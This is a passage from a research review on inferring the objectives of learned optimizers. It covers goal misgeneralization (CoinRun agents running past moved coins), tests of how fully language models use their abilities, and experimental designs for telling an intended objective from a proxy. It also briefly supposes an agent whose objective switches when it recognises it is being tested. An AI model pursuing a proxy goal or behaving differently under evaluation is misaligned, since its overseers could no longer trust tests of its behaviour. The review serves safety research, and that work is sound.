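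So a sensible pair can be at most slightly simpler than a degenerate one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that for humans the sensible pair is much more complex, because it would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The pair would also have to specify which behavior counts as biased, and people disagree about that with one another and sometimes with themselves.

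That conjecture is less convincing for some learned optimizers. If a chess program consists of a search routine and a score for winning, those two parts may be the shortest description of its policy. A degenerate pair would then have to contain the same routine and score, plus the wrapping. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a degenerate pair that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. But a network that mixes search with rules of thumb may not separate cleanly into a search routine and a score.

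The size of the gap also depends on the language the programs are written in. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. A language could even use the single symbol 0 for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the wrapping to be short, and they acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. When two pairs are close in length, the choice of language can determine which is shorter. For example, if "minimize" is as short a word as "maximize", the reversed pair may be no longer than the original.

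Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be equally complex would exclude all three, but an observer could still use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the others.

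Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add "normative assumptions" about which objectives are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A follow-up, *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that simple ones can be enough to pick out a reasonable reward function.

### When a false belief looks like an objective

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and, judging by the odds, expect to win. Or she may want him to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and, judging by his confidence, expect to lose. The two objectives are exact opposites, and either could explain the call.

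An agent that pursues the coin and believes the coin is always at the right-hand end of the corridor behaves just like an agent that tries to reach that end. The belief is reasonable, because the coin was always there during training.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming they know either the beliefs or the objective. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed each server wanted to win the game, then inferred what the servers believed about how the direction of a serve affected their chances. More often, economists assume that people's beliefs are accurate and infer their preferences. With a learned optimizer, neither assumption is safe in unfamiliar situations. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring the rewards of several interacting agents, still estimates their beliefs first and leaves inferring both together to future work.

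An optimizer's mistake can reveal its objective if the observer knows what the mistake is. In an example from *Human irrationality*, two rewards lie near a hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behavior doesn't show which one it prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

Observers can also be wrong about which options an agent had. For example, they might infer that an agent doesn't want what is at the top of a ladder when it simply can't climb. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes earlier work in which such errors were sometimes catastrophic for the inferred reward.

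### Assumptions that might help

Researchers usually assume that the agent plans nearly optimally. This rules out the reversed pair and implies that an agent that walks away from the coin isn't pursuing it. But the assumption is most plausible in situations like those in training, where the same steps lead to both the coin and the right end, and least plausible in new situations, where the steps differ. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far behavior can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Even a very small departure can be enough, as in the earlier example of a slightly wrong discount factor.

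Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others couldn't see far ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. The researchers used a neural network to model the planner.

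In one method, Shah and colleagues gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 grids and trained it to predict what the demonstrator would do. They then froze the network and adjusted the rewards in 1,000 other grids until its predictions matched the demonstrator's behavior there. In the other method, they used no known rewards. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

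Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by planning perfectly for it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned. On average, the method with known rewards scored 90 percent and the one with a near-optimal start scored 86 percent, compared with 80 percent for assuming Boltzmann choice and 67 percent for assuming optimal choice. Learning the planner therefore helped, but a neural network plans imprecisely. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm scored 98 percent, while the method with known rewards scored about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss of precision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

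When they left out the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards scored only 3 percent, which makes them practically worthless. Yet this version best predicted what demonstrators would do in new grids. It correctly predicted 72 percent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, while no other version exceeded 64 percent. The theorem allows this because a wrong planner and a wrong reward can together produce the right behavior.

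Tasks with a known reward are also hard to find for a learned optimizer. The developer knows the training objective but not the internal one, so calibrating the planner on training tasks assumes part of what the developer is trying to infer. Someone who assumed the corridor agent was pursuing the coin, and then saw it walk away from a coin on the left, would conclude that its planner can't see to the left.

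An observer could also restrict what the objective may refer to. If rewards can depend only on the square the agent reaches, this rules out a reward for each step right, but the indifferent planner still fits. Shah and colleagues allowed only rewards that depended on location, and without the near-optimal start they still inferred worthless rewards. Even if the only candidates are the coin and the right end, an agent that can't see to its left could be pursuing either. The observer needs to know what the agent can see, which a developer may be able to test.

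### What a developer can test

If the agent walks away from the coin in all 1,000 trials, random error isn't the cause, though a blind spot may be. The training record helps us judge how likely a blind spot is. In the corridor, the agent never needed to look left for the coin. But if it had learned to avoid obstacles on its left, blindness on that side would be a poor explanation.

Developers can also save copies of a system throughout training and compare their errors. Errors that disappear with practice are more likely to have been mistakes, although training can change the objective as well as the skill. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents that are still learning, and points out that earlier methods for modeling human mistakes assume that people's behavior doesn't change over time.

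A developer can ask a language model playing the corridor game where the coin is. If it answers correctly and still walks away, failure to see the coin is a much less likely explanation. But a system can have an ability and not use it during a larger task.

### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use the abilities they have. They define goal-directedness as

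$$GD = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c} E[R_{\pi_c}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

The numerator is how much better the model does than random choice, π₀. The denominator is how much better than random choice it would do if it fully used its relevant abilities, c. A score of 1 means that it used them fully, and 0 that it did no better than random choice. A score above 1 means that the researchers misjudged its abilities.

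One task gave a model three to five blocks and asked it to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimeters tall, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent. To find out how well the model could measure, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated thousands of towers by adding errors from that task to the true heights and picking the two blocks that looked tallest.

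For example, two random blocks make a tower 15 centimeters tall on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 centimeters but averages only 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. Suppose another model measures badly and can average only 16 centimeters. If it does average 16, it scores 1, even though its towers are shorter.

In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version they only had to name the arrangement. In another they had to build it while the environment sometimes replaced their actions with random ones or distracted them with passages from Wikipedia. The hardest version also required measuring the blocks.

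Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, all since superseded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on the tasks that involved measuring, but the gap was too small to be certain. Both scored very high on building an arrangement from known heights, even though no model did that task perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were excellent at building a specified arrangement as a separate task, but did no better than the other models when the building was part of a larger task.

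Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. That is hard to explain as a lack of ability or a failure to understand the task.

The models might have done worse on larger tasks because there was more text to keep track of. To check, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the smaller tasks one after another in a single conversation. They generally did better than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation. When the instructions told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved but still fell short of what its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse.

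The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that was equally careless on both would seem less able than it was, and its score would be too high. The method also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A low score could mean that the model had another objective, such as finishing quickly, which training may have encouraged, but the score would not identify that objective.

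### Do the errors have a direction?

Errors caused by a lack of ability should become more common as a task gets harder, whereas errors caused by a different aim should favour some other outcome. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for both patterns in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a complete map of a grid as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time.

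The optimizer did make more errors on harder grids. It made an optimal move 97 percent of the time on 7-by-7 grids but only 79 percent of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Its moves were always optimal on grids with no inner walls, but only 67 percent were optimal in mazes.

Arghal and colleagues then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows with columns, and exchanged the start and the goal, all of which kept the difficulty the same. None of these changes made a significant difference. In the corridor, reflection would have exposed the problem, because an agent that always walks right reaches the coin every time in training and never in the mirror image. But reflection would not have shown whether the agent was pursuing the right-hand end or couldn't see to its left.

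Another set of grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Only about 3 percent of its moves were non-optimal, and 75 percent of those were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short paths, it took the one with the key 67 percent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 percent of runs in this grid and 76 percent in the same grid without a key, but with about 100 runs of each kind, the difference could easily be chance.

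Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions. The model may have acquired a weak objective of collecting keys, or it may have been pursuing the goal square and wrongly expected to need the key, and the published behavior fits both explanations.

Arghal and colleagues had also planned to test models on grids that were partly hidden until the model explored them. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps unnecessarily, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, made all of these mistakes except walking into walls. The researchers set these tests aside because they couldn't tell whether the mistakes came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

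For the fully visible grids, the researchers looked beyond the model's outputs and used its activations to reconstruct its picture of the grid. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. Some of these moves would have been right by chance, but the result suggests that many of the errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than from a different aim.

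## What data would separate the intended objective from a proxy?

Data can separate the intended objective from a proxy only if they come from situations where the two lead to different behavior. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Whatever odds an observer gave the two candidates before watching the system, the odds afterwards are

$$\frac{P(\text{intended} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{proxy})} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{intended})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{proxy})}$$

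When the coin is on the right of the corridor, an agent that pursues the coin takes the same steps as one that pursues the right end. The steps are therefore equally likely under either objective, and the ratio of the two likelihoods stays at 1 even after a million episodes. In a distinguishing environment, such as the corridor with the coin on the left, the ratio can take other values.

Moving the coin doesn't always create a distinguishing environment. If the coin lies on square 4, an agent seeking the coin and an agent seeking the right end both step right from square 3, and the second picks up the coin on its way. Walling off the right end isn't much better. An agent that pursues the end can no longer reach it, so we can't predict from that objective where the agent will go, and it may wander onto the coin.

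Two candidate objectives can also have the same best action but differ in how bad a mistake would be. The frequency of mistakes is then some evidence about which objective is the right one, but only for an observer who trusts the noise model.

### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the right end next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

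An agent that ignores the coin will often touch it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often an agent would run into a coin it couldn't see. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

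Collecting the coin is therefore weak evidence that the agent is pursuing it. Suppose an agent pursuing the coin would collect it in 95 percent of these levels. Then each coin collected favors the coin over the right end as the agent's objective by only 1.7 to 1, while each coin missed favors the right end by about 9 to 1. A developer can get stronger evidence from each level by placing the coin where an agent would have to leave its route to reach it.

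When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it in the test, and the effect grew as they randomized more levels. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of each training level. The agent could then find coins anywhere in a level, including where it had never seen one.

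The same approach worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and these agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Developers who vary the training data therefore still have to test whether they varied it enough.

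#### Right, or up to the wall?

If an agent runs past the coin, the coin is not its objective, but this doesn't show what its objective is. In training, the coin was always next to a wall, so the agents might have been heading for the wall rather than moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. An agent whose objective was the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

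The training method also used a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. Someone who inferred the agent's objective from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

For another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent usually went for the gem, and did so 89 percent of the time when the red line wasn't in the way. The test separates color from shape, but whether choosing the gem was a mistake depends on what the designers meant by the yellow line.

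Langosco and colleagues note that this kind of failure can occur without learned optimization, which their work does not demonstrate.

### How rare can distinguishing levels be?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how many distinguishing levels training needs. In the paper, a level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does substantially worse on the intended objective, and non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended objective.

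Their first theorem explains why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If one level in a hundred is distinguishing, that gap is at most 0.01. In practice, training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so it may produce one that pursues the proxy.

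The alternative is to let an adversary choose the levels, looking for those with high regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. By a second theorem, if an agent's regret is at most ε even on the adversary's worst choice of levels, its score is within ε of the best possible on every mixture of levels. Otherwise, the adversary would have chosen a mixture where the agent did worse.

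Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys and use them to open chests. Training levels usually had three keys and ten chests, while test levels had ten keys and three chests.

With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the intended objective only if about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1 percent in the dish maze. The adversarial methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. The best adversary, which could edit levels and was given the highest possible score on each, worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When the same adversary had to estimate the highest possible score from past attempts, it did worse than random levels in the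 chest maze. Agents there rarely scored well on distinguishing levels by chance, so the adversary underestimated how far their scores fell below the highest possible.

This kind of search is useful for diagnosis as well as training, because nobody has to identify the proxy beforehand. The adversary needs only a score for the intended objective and a way to generate levels. But high regret could also mean that the agent lacks the ability to do well on a level.

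To check for this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed that the agents did well on non-distinguishing levels. They also scored the agents on distinguishing levels with a reward never used in training, such as 1 for reaching the corner or the dish. Agents that scored low for the cheese scored high for the corner or the dish. In the chest maze, they counted the keys each agent carried, since an agent can use only three keys on three chests. The agents were failing at the intended objective while competently pursuing the proxy.

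Another test used 122 versions of one maze, each with the same walls and starting position but the cheese in a different square. Even some of the better agents did badly when the cheese was in particular squares, which an average over random mazes could easily have hidden.

The method assumes that developers can create levels that distinguish the intended objective from a proxy, and that they can score those levels correctly. If a system would pursue a proxy only when it controlled real money or infrastructure, a developer may be unable to build a realistic level that tests for it.

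### How much evidence does one trial provide?

Suppose the coin and the right end lie in different directions, and an agent that seeks either one goes towards it in 90 percent of trials. Each trial in which the agent goes towards the right end multiplies the odds that it seeks the right end rather than the coin by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so two such trials multiply them by 81. A trial in which the agent goes towards the coin divides the odds by 9.

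If the agent is pursuing the intended objective, each trial multiplies the odds in favor of that objective by an average of 9 to the power 0.8, or about 5.8. About four trials therefore give average odds of 1,000 to 1. Each trial changes the odds by a factor of 9, however, so an observer who continues until the odds pass 1,000 to 1 will need five trials on average. If the observer instead draws levels at random and only one in a hundred is distinguishing, getting the same evidence takes about 390 trials. About one in 50 runs of that length will include no distinguishing level.

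This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, so exact repeats add no evidence if the network always responds to the same input in the same way. Outcomes in different levels may also share a cause, such as a blind spot on the agent's left. Treating the 114 passes through the permeable wall as independent, at 9 to 1 each, would give odds with 109 digits, which is too high to be credible. The observer needs levels that differ in every respect that might matter, and should count failures with a common cause as roughly one failure.

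Error rates may also differ in unfamiliar levels. Suppose a coin-seeker finds a moved coin only 60 percent of the time and otherwise goes to the right end, while an agent that pursues the right end still gets there 90 percent of the time. A trip to the right end then favors the right-end objective over the coin objective by only 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1. The observer should estimate error rates from levels about as unusual as the test levels.

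A bigger problem is that the real objective may not be one of the two candidates. Suppose the observer adds "go to the wall" as a third candidate, starts with all three equally likely, and runs only trials where the wall is at the right end. The behavior favors both the right end and the wall over the coin by 1,000 to 1. The coin's probability falls to 0.05 percent, but the other two are left with just under 50 percent each, and more trials of this kind will never separate them. An observer who had left out the wall would have put the probability of the right end at 99.9 percent.

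An agent that fetches a yellow coin in every trial may be pursuing coins or yellow objects, so the observer also needs trials with yellow balls and with coins of other colors.

### Choosing the next environment

When only a few candidates are left, a person can usually think of a level that separates them. When the reward function has many unknown numbers, an algorithm can choose the environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) first separates two sources of ambiguity. One is representational ambiguity, which comes from how a reward is written, such as its scale, and also includes the constant reward that fits any behavior.

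Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards lead to the same behavior in the environments tested so far but would lead to different behavior in another one. A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the right end are an example. Amin and Singh argue that representational ambiguity is mostly harmless and that an observer can remove experimental ambiguity by choosing the right environments.

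A hypothetical experimenter can make any action lead to any state and observes what the agent would do in every state. The reward depends only on the state the agent reaches. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs the states and lets the agent choose between staying and moving to the other state in its pair. Each experiment compares all the pairs at once and eliminates half of the remaining states. A similar series of experiments finds the worst state.

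In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30 percent chance of the best state, the current state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The experimenter can narrow down this value by repeatedly halving the range, for all states at once. The number of experiments therefore grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the allowed error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, it takes ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven for the gambles, or 27 in all.

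#### A greedy method

Real experimenters can't rearrange the world this freely, so Amin and Singh propose a greedy method for them. After each experiment, the method picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the rewards that still fit the agent's behavior, whatever the agent does next. An experiment tends to rule out less when others have already been done, which lets Amin and Singh prove that the greedy method needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy.

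They tested an approximate version on simulated agents in a 10-by-10 grid, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts got the value of some square wrong by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error was about 0.27 with the greedy method and 0.97 with the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. The greedy method reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

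The same idea works for the corridor agent whose reward gives weight w to the coin and 1 − w to the right end. Suppose it has walked left to the coin from every square, so w is at least 0.55. Repeating those trials would not narrow the range, but testing the agent in a longer corridor, with the coin 12 steps farther away than the right end, would. With a discount factor β of 0.9, the agent would go for the coin only if w were above 0.78, so either result would eliminate about half of the range. If it did go for the coin, the next corridor should put the coin 20 steps farther away, where the threshold is 0.89.

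If the observer doesn't know β, longer corridors are not enough to find w. An agent with a β of 0.9 and a w of 0.78 would behave just like one with a β of 0.95 and a w of 0.65, whatever the distances. A gamble can separate them. Suppose both targets are equally far away, but a trapdoor on the way to the coin sometimes ends the episode with no reward. The first agent will go for the coin if its chance of reaching it is above about 28 percent, and the second if the chance is above about 54 percent. Because the distances are equal, this threshold depends only on w. Once the observer knows w, they can use the longer corridors to find β.

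### When two environments are enough

If the agent is a Boltzmann chooser, an observer may need far fewer environments. As explained earlier, a single environment leaves the value function completely open. In two environments, the agent has two policies, π₁ and π₂, and two value functions, v₁ and v₂, but only one reward. Both formulas for that reward must give the same answer in every state and for every action:

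$$\lambda \log \pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \beta_1 \sum_{s'} p_1(s' \mid s,a)\, v_1(s') = \lambda \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \beta_2 \sum_{s'} p_2(s' \mid s,a)\, v_2(s')$$

Cao and colleagues proved that if the two environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. Observing two agents in the same environment can also be enough if they share a reward but have different discount factors.

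Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and an agent in either room can stay or move to the other. The noise level λ is 1. One agent has a discount factor of 0, so only the immediate reward affects its choices, and it chooses each action half of the time. Staying and moving must therefore give the same immediate reward in each room. Another agent has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.9. It moves to B 73 percent of the time when it is in A, and stays 73 percent of the time when it is in B.

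The second agent's preference for B can come only from future rewards. At this noise level, choosing an action 73 percent of the time means that its value is higher by 1, so B's future value must be higher than A's by 1/0.9, or 1.11. By the formula, the reward for every action in B is therefore 1.11 higher than for every action in A. Neither agent's choices alone would have shown this. The first agent seems indifferent to everything, and the second might be choosing B because it gets a reward for ending up there, regardless of what comes later.

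Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restated the condition in a form that a computer can easily check. With n states, the two value functions contain 2n unknown numbers. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the coefficients of the equations form a matrix of rank 2n − 1, which leaves only one combination of the unknowns free. If only the discount factor differs, the condition depends on whether the available actions have sufficiently different effects.

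Rolland and colleagues simulated agents moving in a grid of 100 squares. They could recover the reward, up to a constant, by observing one agent in a grid where 20 percent of moves went in a random direction and another in a grid where 40 percent did. They could also recover it by observing two agents with different discount factors in the same grid.

#### Predicting without the full reward

Sometimes no number of environments is enough to tell two objectives apart. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes something that the agent can't influence and that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. An agent that enjoys sunshine may behave just like one that doesn't care about it. A developer usually won't mind, because the difference doesn't affect what the agent does.

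A prediction doesn't always require a unique reward. According to Rolland and colleagues, the agents observed so far are enough to predict behavior in a new environment if observing an agent there would not narrow down the reward any further. In one test, wind pushed agents around a grid, and the chances of each wind direction varied between environments. After observing agents in four such environments, Rolland and colleagues could predict optimal behavior under any other mixture of winds, although they still could not determine the reward.

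### How a learned optimizer can break the assumptions

Amin and Singh assume that the agent plans perfectly. Cao et al. and Rolland et al. assume a form of Boltzmann choice with a known noise level. All three groups assume that the observer knows the discount factors, and that both the observer and the agent know how each environment works. A network that has never encountered slippery floors may plan as if every step will succeed, and the observer would then misread its choices.

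These results assume that a reward depends either on the state the agent reaches or on the current state and action. If it can depend on all three, potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor, so changing how the environment works can't reveal whether the reward was shaped.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can lead an observer to infer the wrong reward. Suppose the observer in the two-room example thinks the second agent's discount factor is 0.5. The same behavior now implies that B's reward is 2 higher than A's, instead of 1.11 higher. This reward fits all the data perfectly, so the observer cannot detect the mistake from the data. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied the general problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* and found that with wrong discount factors, either no reward fits the behavior,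 or exactly one fits (up to a constant) and it may not be the true one. In their experiments with more than two agents, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so adding agents helped rule out wrong guesses.

A developer usually can't adjust a trained network's discount factor. They could train one network to be shortsighted and another to be farsighted, but the two may learn different internal objectives. Putting the same network in two environments is easier, but its objective might still change between them.

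#### If the objective changes with the environment

All of these methods combine evidence by assuming that the agent has the same objective in every environment. A learned optimizer might instead pursue coins in blue-walled corridors and the right end in red-walled ones. Its behavior would then imply that w is at least 0.55 in the blue corridors and at most 0.45 in the red ones. No single w fits both, so the observer can tell that something has changed.

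Two environments often provide too few checks to detect such a change. Suppose there are 100 states and two actions, and the two environments meet the condition for identifying the reward. The observer has 200 equations, which can determine 199 combinations of the 200 unknowns. That leaves only one equation to check whether the two policies could share a reward. If the objective has changed but the policies pass that check, the calculation will return a reward that the agent never pursued in either environment. A third environment adds 200 equations but only 100 unknowns, which leaves at least 101 checks.

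An observer could also treat "pursue coins where the walls are blue and the right end where they are red" as a single objective. This fits the data but doesn't predict what the agent will do in a corridor with green walls. A more useful candidate would explain what makes the agent switch. For example, it might pursue coins only when the walls match a color from training. The switch might also depend on whether the agent recognizes that it is being tested.

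### Getting an agent to reveal its goal early

Goal recognition design studies how to arrange an environment so that an observer can identify an agent's goal as early as possible. Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced this branch of automated planning in 2014. Their measure, worst-case distinctiveness, is the largest number of steps an agent can take while still following a best route to more than one possible goal.

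For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of a room seven squares wide and seven deep, with a coin in the top left corner and an exit in the top right. Either target takes nine steps to reach, six up and three to the side. The agent could take all six steps up before turning, so the measure is 6. If the designer blocks the square directly above the starting point, the agent has to step left or right first. The measure falls to 0, and neither route gets longer.

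The basic version of the measure assumes that the designer knows all the possible goals and that the agent takes a shortest route to one of them. If the agent wanders or takes a longer route to hide its goal, the goal can stay ambiguous for longer. The measure is still useful for choosing test levels. If two candidate goals lead to different first steps, a short run is enough, and the agent has fewer chances to make an unrelated mistake before the informative choice.

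### What to collect

For an agent like the one in CoinRun, a developer who wants to separate the intended objective from its rivals should collect the following:

1. **Predictions made in advance.** For each level, the developer should write down what every candidate predicts and how often an agent pursuing it would err. The candidates should include things that were always near the reward in training, such as the wall, and things that helped to obtain it, such as keys.
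2. **Levels that separate each pair of candidates.** Comparing every candidate only with the coin would leave the right end and the wall tied. The targets should lie in different directions, so that the agent can't collect one on its way to the other. About five informative trials per pair would do if errors were independent and as rare as one in ten, but a developer should plan for several times as many.
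3. **Matched sets of levels.** Within each set, only one detail should change, such as the position of the coin or the color of the walls. Different sets should have different layouts, including mirror images, so that a single blind spot can't explain every result.
4. **Baselines for accident and ability.** Runs with an invisible coin show how often the agent would touch it by chance. Scores under each candidate's reward, and on equally difficult levels where the candidates agree, help to show whether the agent is failing or succeeding at something else.
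5. **Some delays and gambles.** These are necessary only if the agent may be pursuing a mixture of targets, or if the developer needs to predict how it will trade one off against another.
6. **Complete records.** A list of successes and failures is not enough. The records should include every step, the options available at the time, the version of the network and any random settings. Repeated runs from the same state are worth including if the network chooses at random, because they show how strongly it prefers one option.
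7. **Levels saved for later.** The developer should keep at least one kind of environment out of the analysis until the other data have produced an objective, then use that objective to predict what the agent will do there. Running some of the earliest levels again, in a different order and setting, would help to reveal whether the objective depends on the circumstances.

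## Do trained networks choose as if they had one stable objective?

Trained networks often choose as if they had one objective when the questions keep the same format, but a new format or an assigned role can change their choices greatly. Most of the evidence comes from researchers' direct questions, such as how to divide a budget or which of two events would be better. Networks can pass many of these tests by following simple rules, and their answers are only weak evidence about what they pursue when they act.

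### Passing with a simple rule

In an early test, *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) examined whether networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, satisfy a version of Caplin and Dean's conditions for choosers with costly attention. For each of five network designs, they compared 20 networks trained for between 10 and 200 passes through the data. Each network could have its own utility for every combination of true class and label, but all 20 had to share one cost of attention. All five groups satisfied the conditions by a clear margin.

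Almost any group of ordinary classifiers would pass this test, however. Suppose a weak network is right 60 percent of the time and a strong one 80 percent, and any label either network gives is more likely to be correct than the alternatives. An observer can assign a correct label a value of 0.6 for the weak network and 0.8 for the strong one, and assign their levels of attention costs of 0.18 and 0.32. The weak network's net payoff is then 0.18, and would be 0.16 with the strong network's attention. The strong network's net payoff is 0.32, and would be 0.30 with the weak network's attention. Neither would gain by switching, so the pair passes. The same method works for any number of networks with different accuracies.

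Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy point out that a single network always passes the test, as does a utility of zero for everything. When they required all 20 networks to share one utility function, the average margin shrank to about a twentieth of its previous size. The utilities they recovered also varied with training. For one network design, a correctly labeled truck had about 120 times the utility of a correctly labeled ship. When training used a different schedule for reducing the step size, the ship had about 12 times the utility of the truck.

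In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran an economists' experiment on GPT-3.5, asking it to divide 100 points between two goods. Each test had 25 budgets with random prices, and they ran 100 tests in each of four settings: two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for itself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. The efficiency index averaged at least 0.997 in every setting, and 81 to 95 of the 100 tests in each setting had no GARP violations. People in a parallel experiment averaged 0.963 to 0.985 on the index. Simulated random choosers violated GARP 99.9 percent of the time, so the model was not choosing at random.

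Many simple rules would also do well on this test. Chen and colleagues estimated the utility function behind the model's choices and got nearly the same one in all four settings. Under that function, when one good cost half as much as the other, the model bought about four times as much of it. The prompt gave prices in the form "1 point = X units", and a model would produce this pattern if it divided its points between the two goods in proportion to their X values. For example, if a point bought 2 units of meat or 1 of tomatoes, the model would spend 67 points on meat and 33 on tomatoes, and get about 133 units of meat and 33 of tomatoes. A model could follow this rule without any attitude to risk, waiting, strangers or food, and its choices would satisfy GARP on any set of budgets.

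The test is easier still to pass with only two goods, because any circle of preferences then includes two purchases that contradict each other directly. With three goods, a buyer can also fail by preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even when no two purchases contradict each other. Adding budgets makes the test harder, because each new purchase can contradict any earlier one. Going from 25 budgets to 50 raises the number of pairs to compare from 300 to 1,225.

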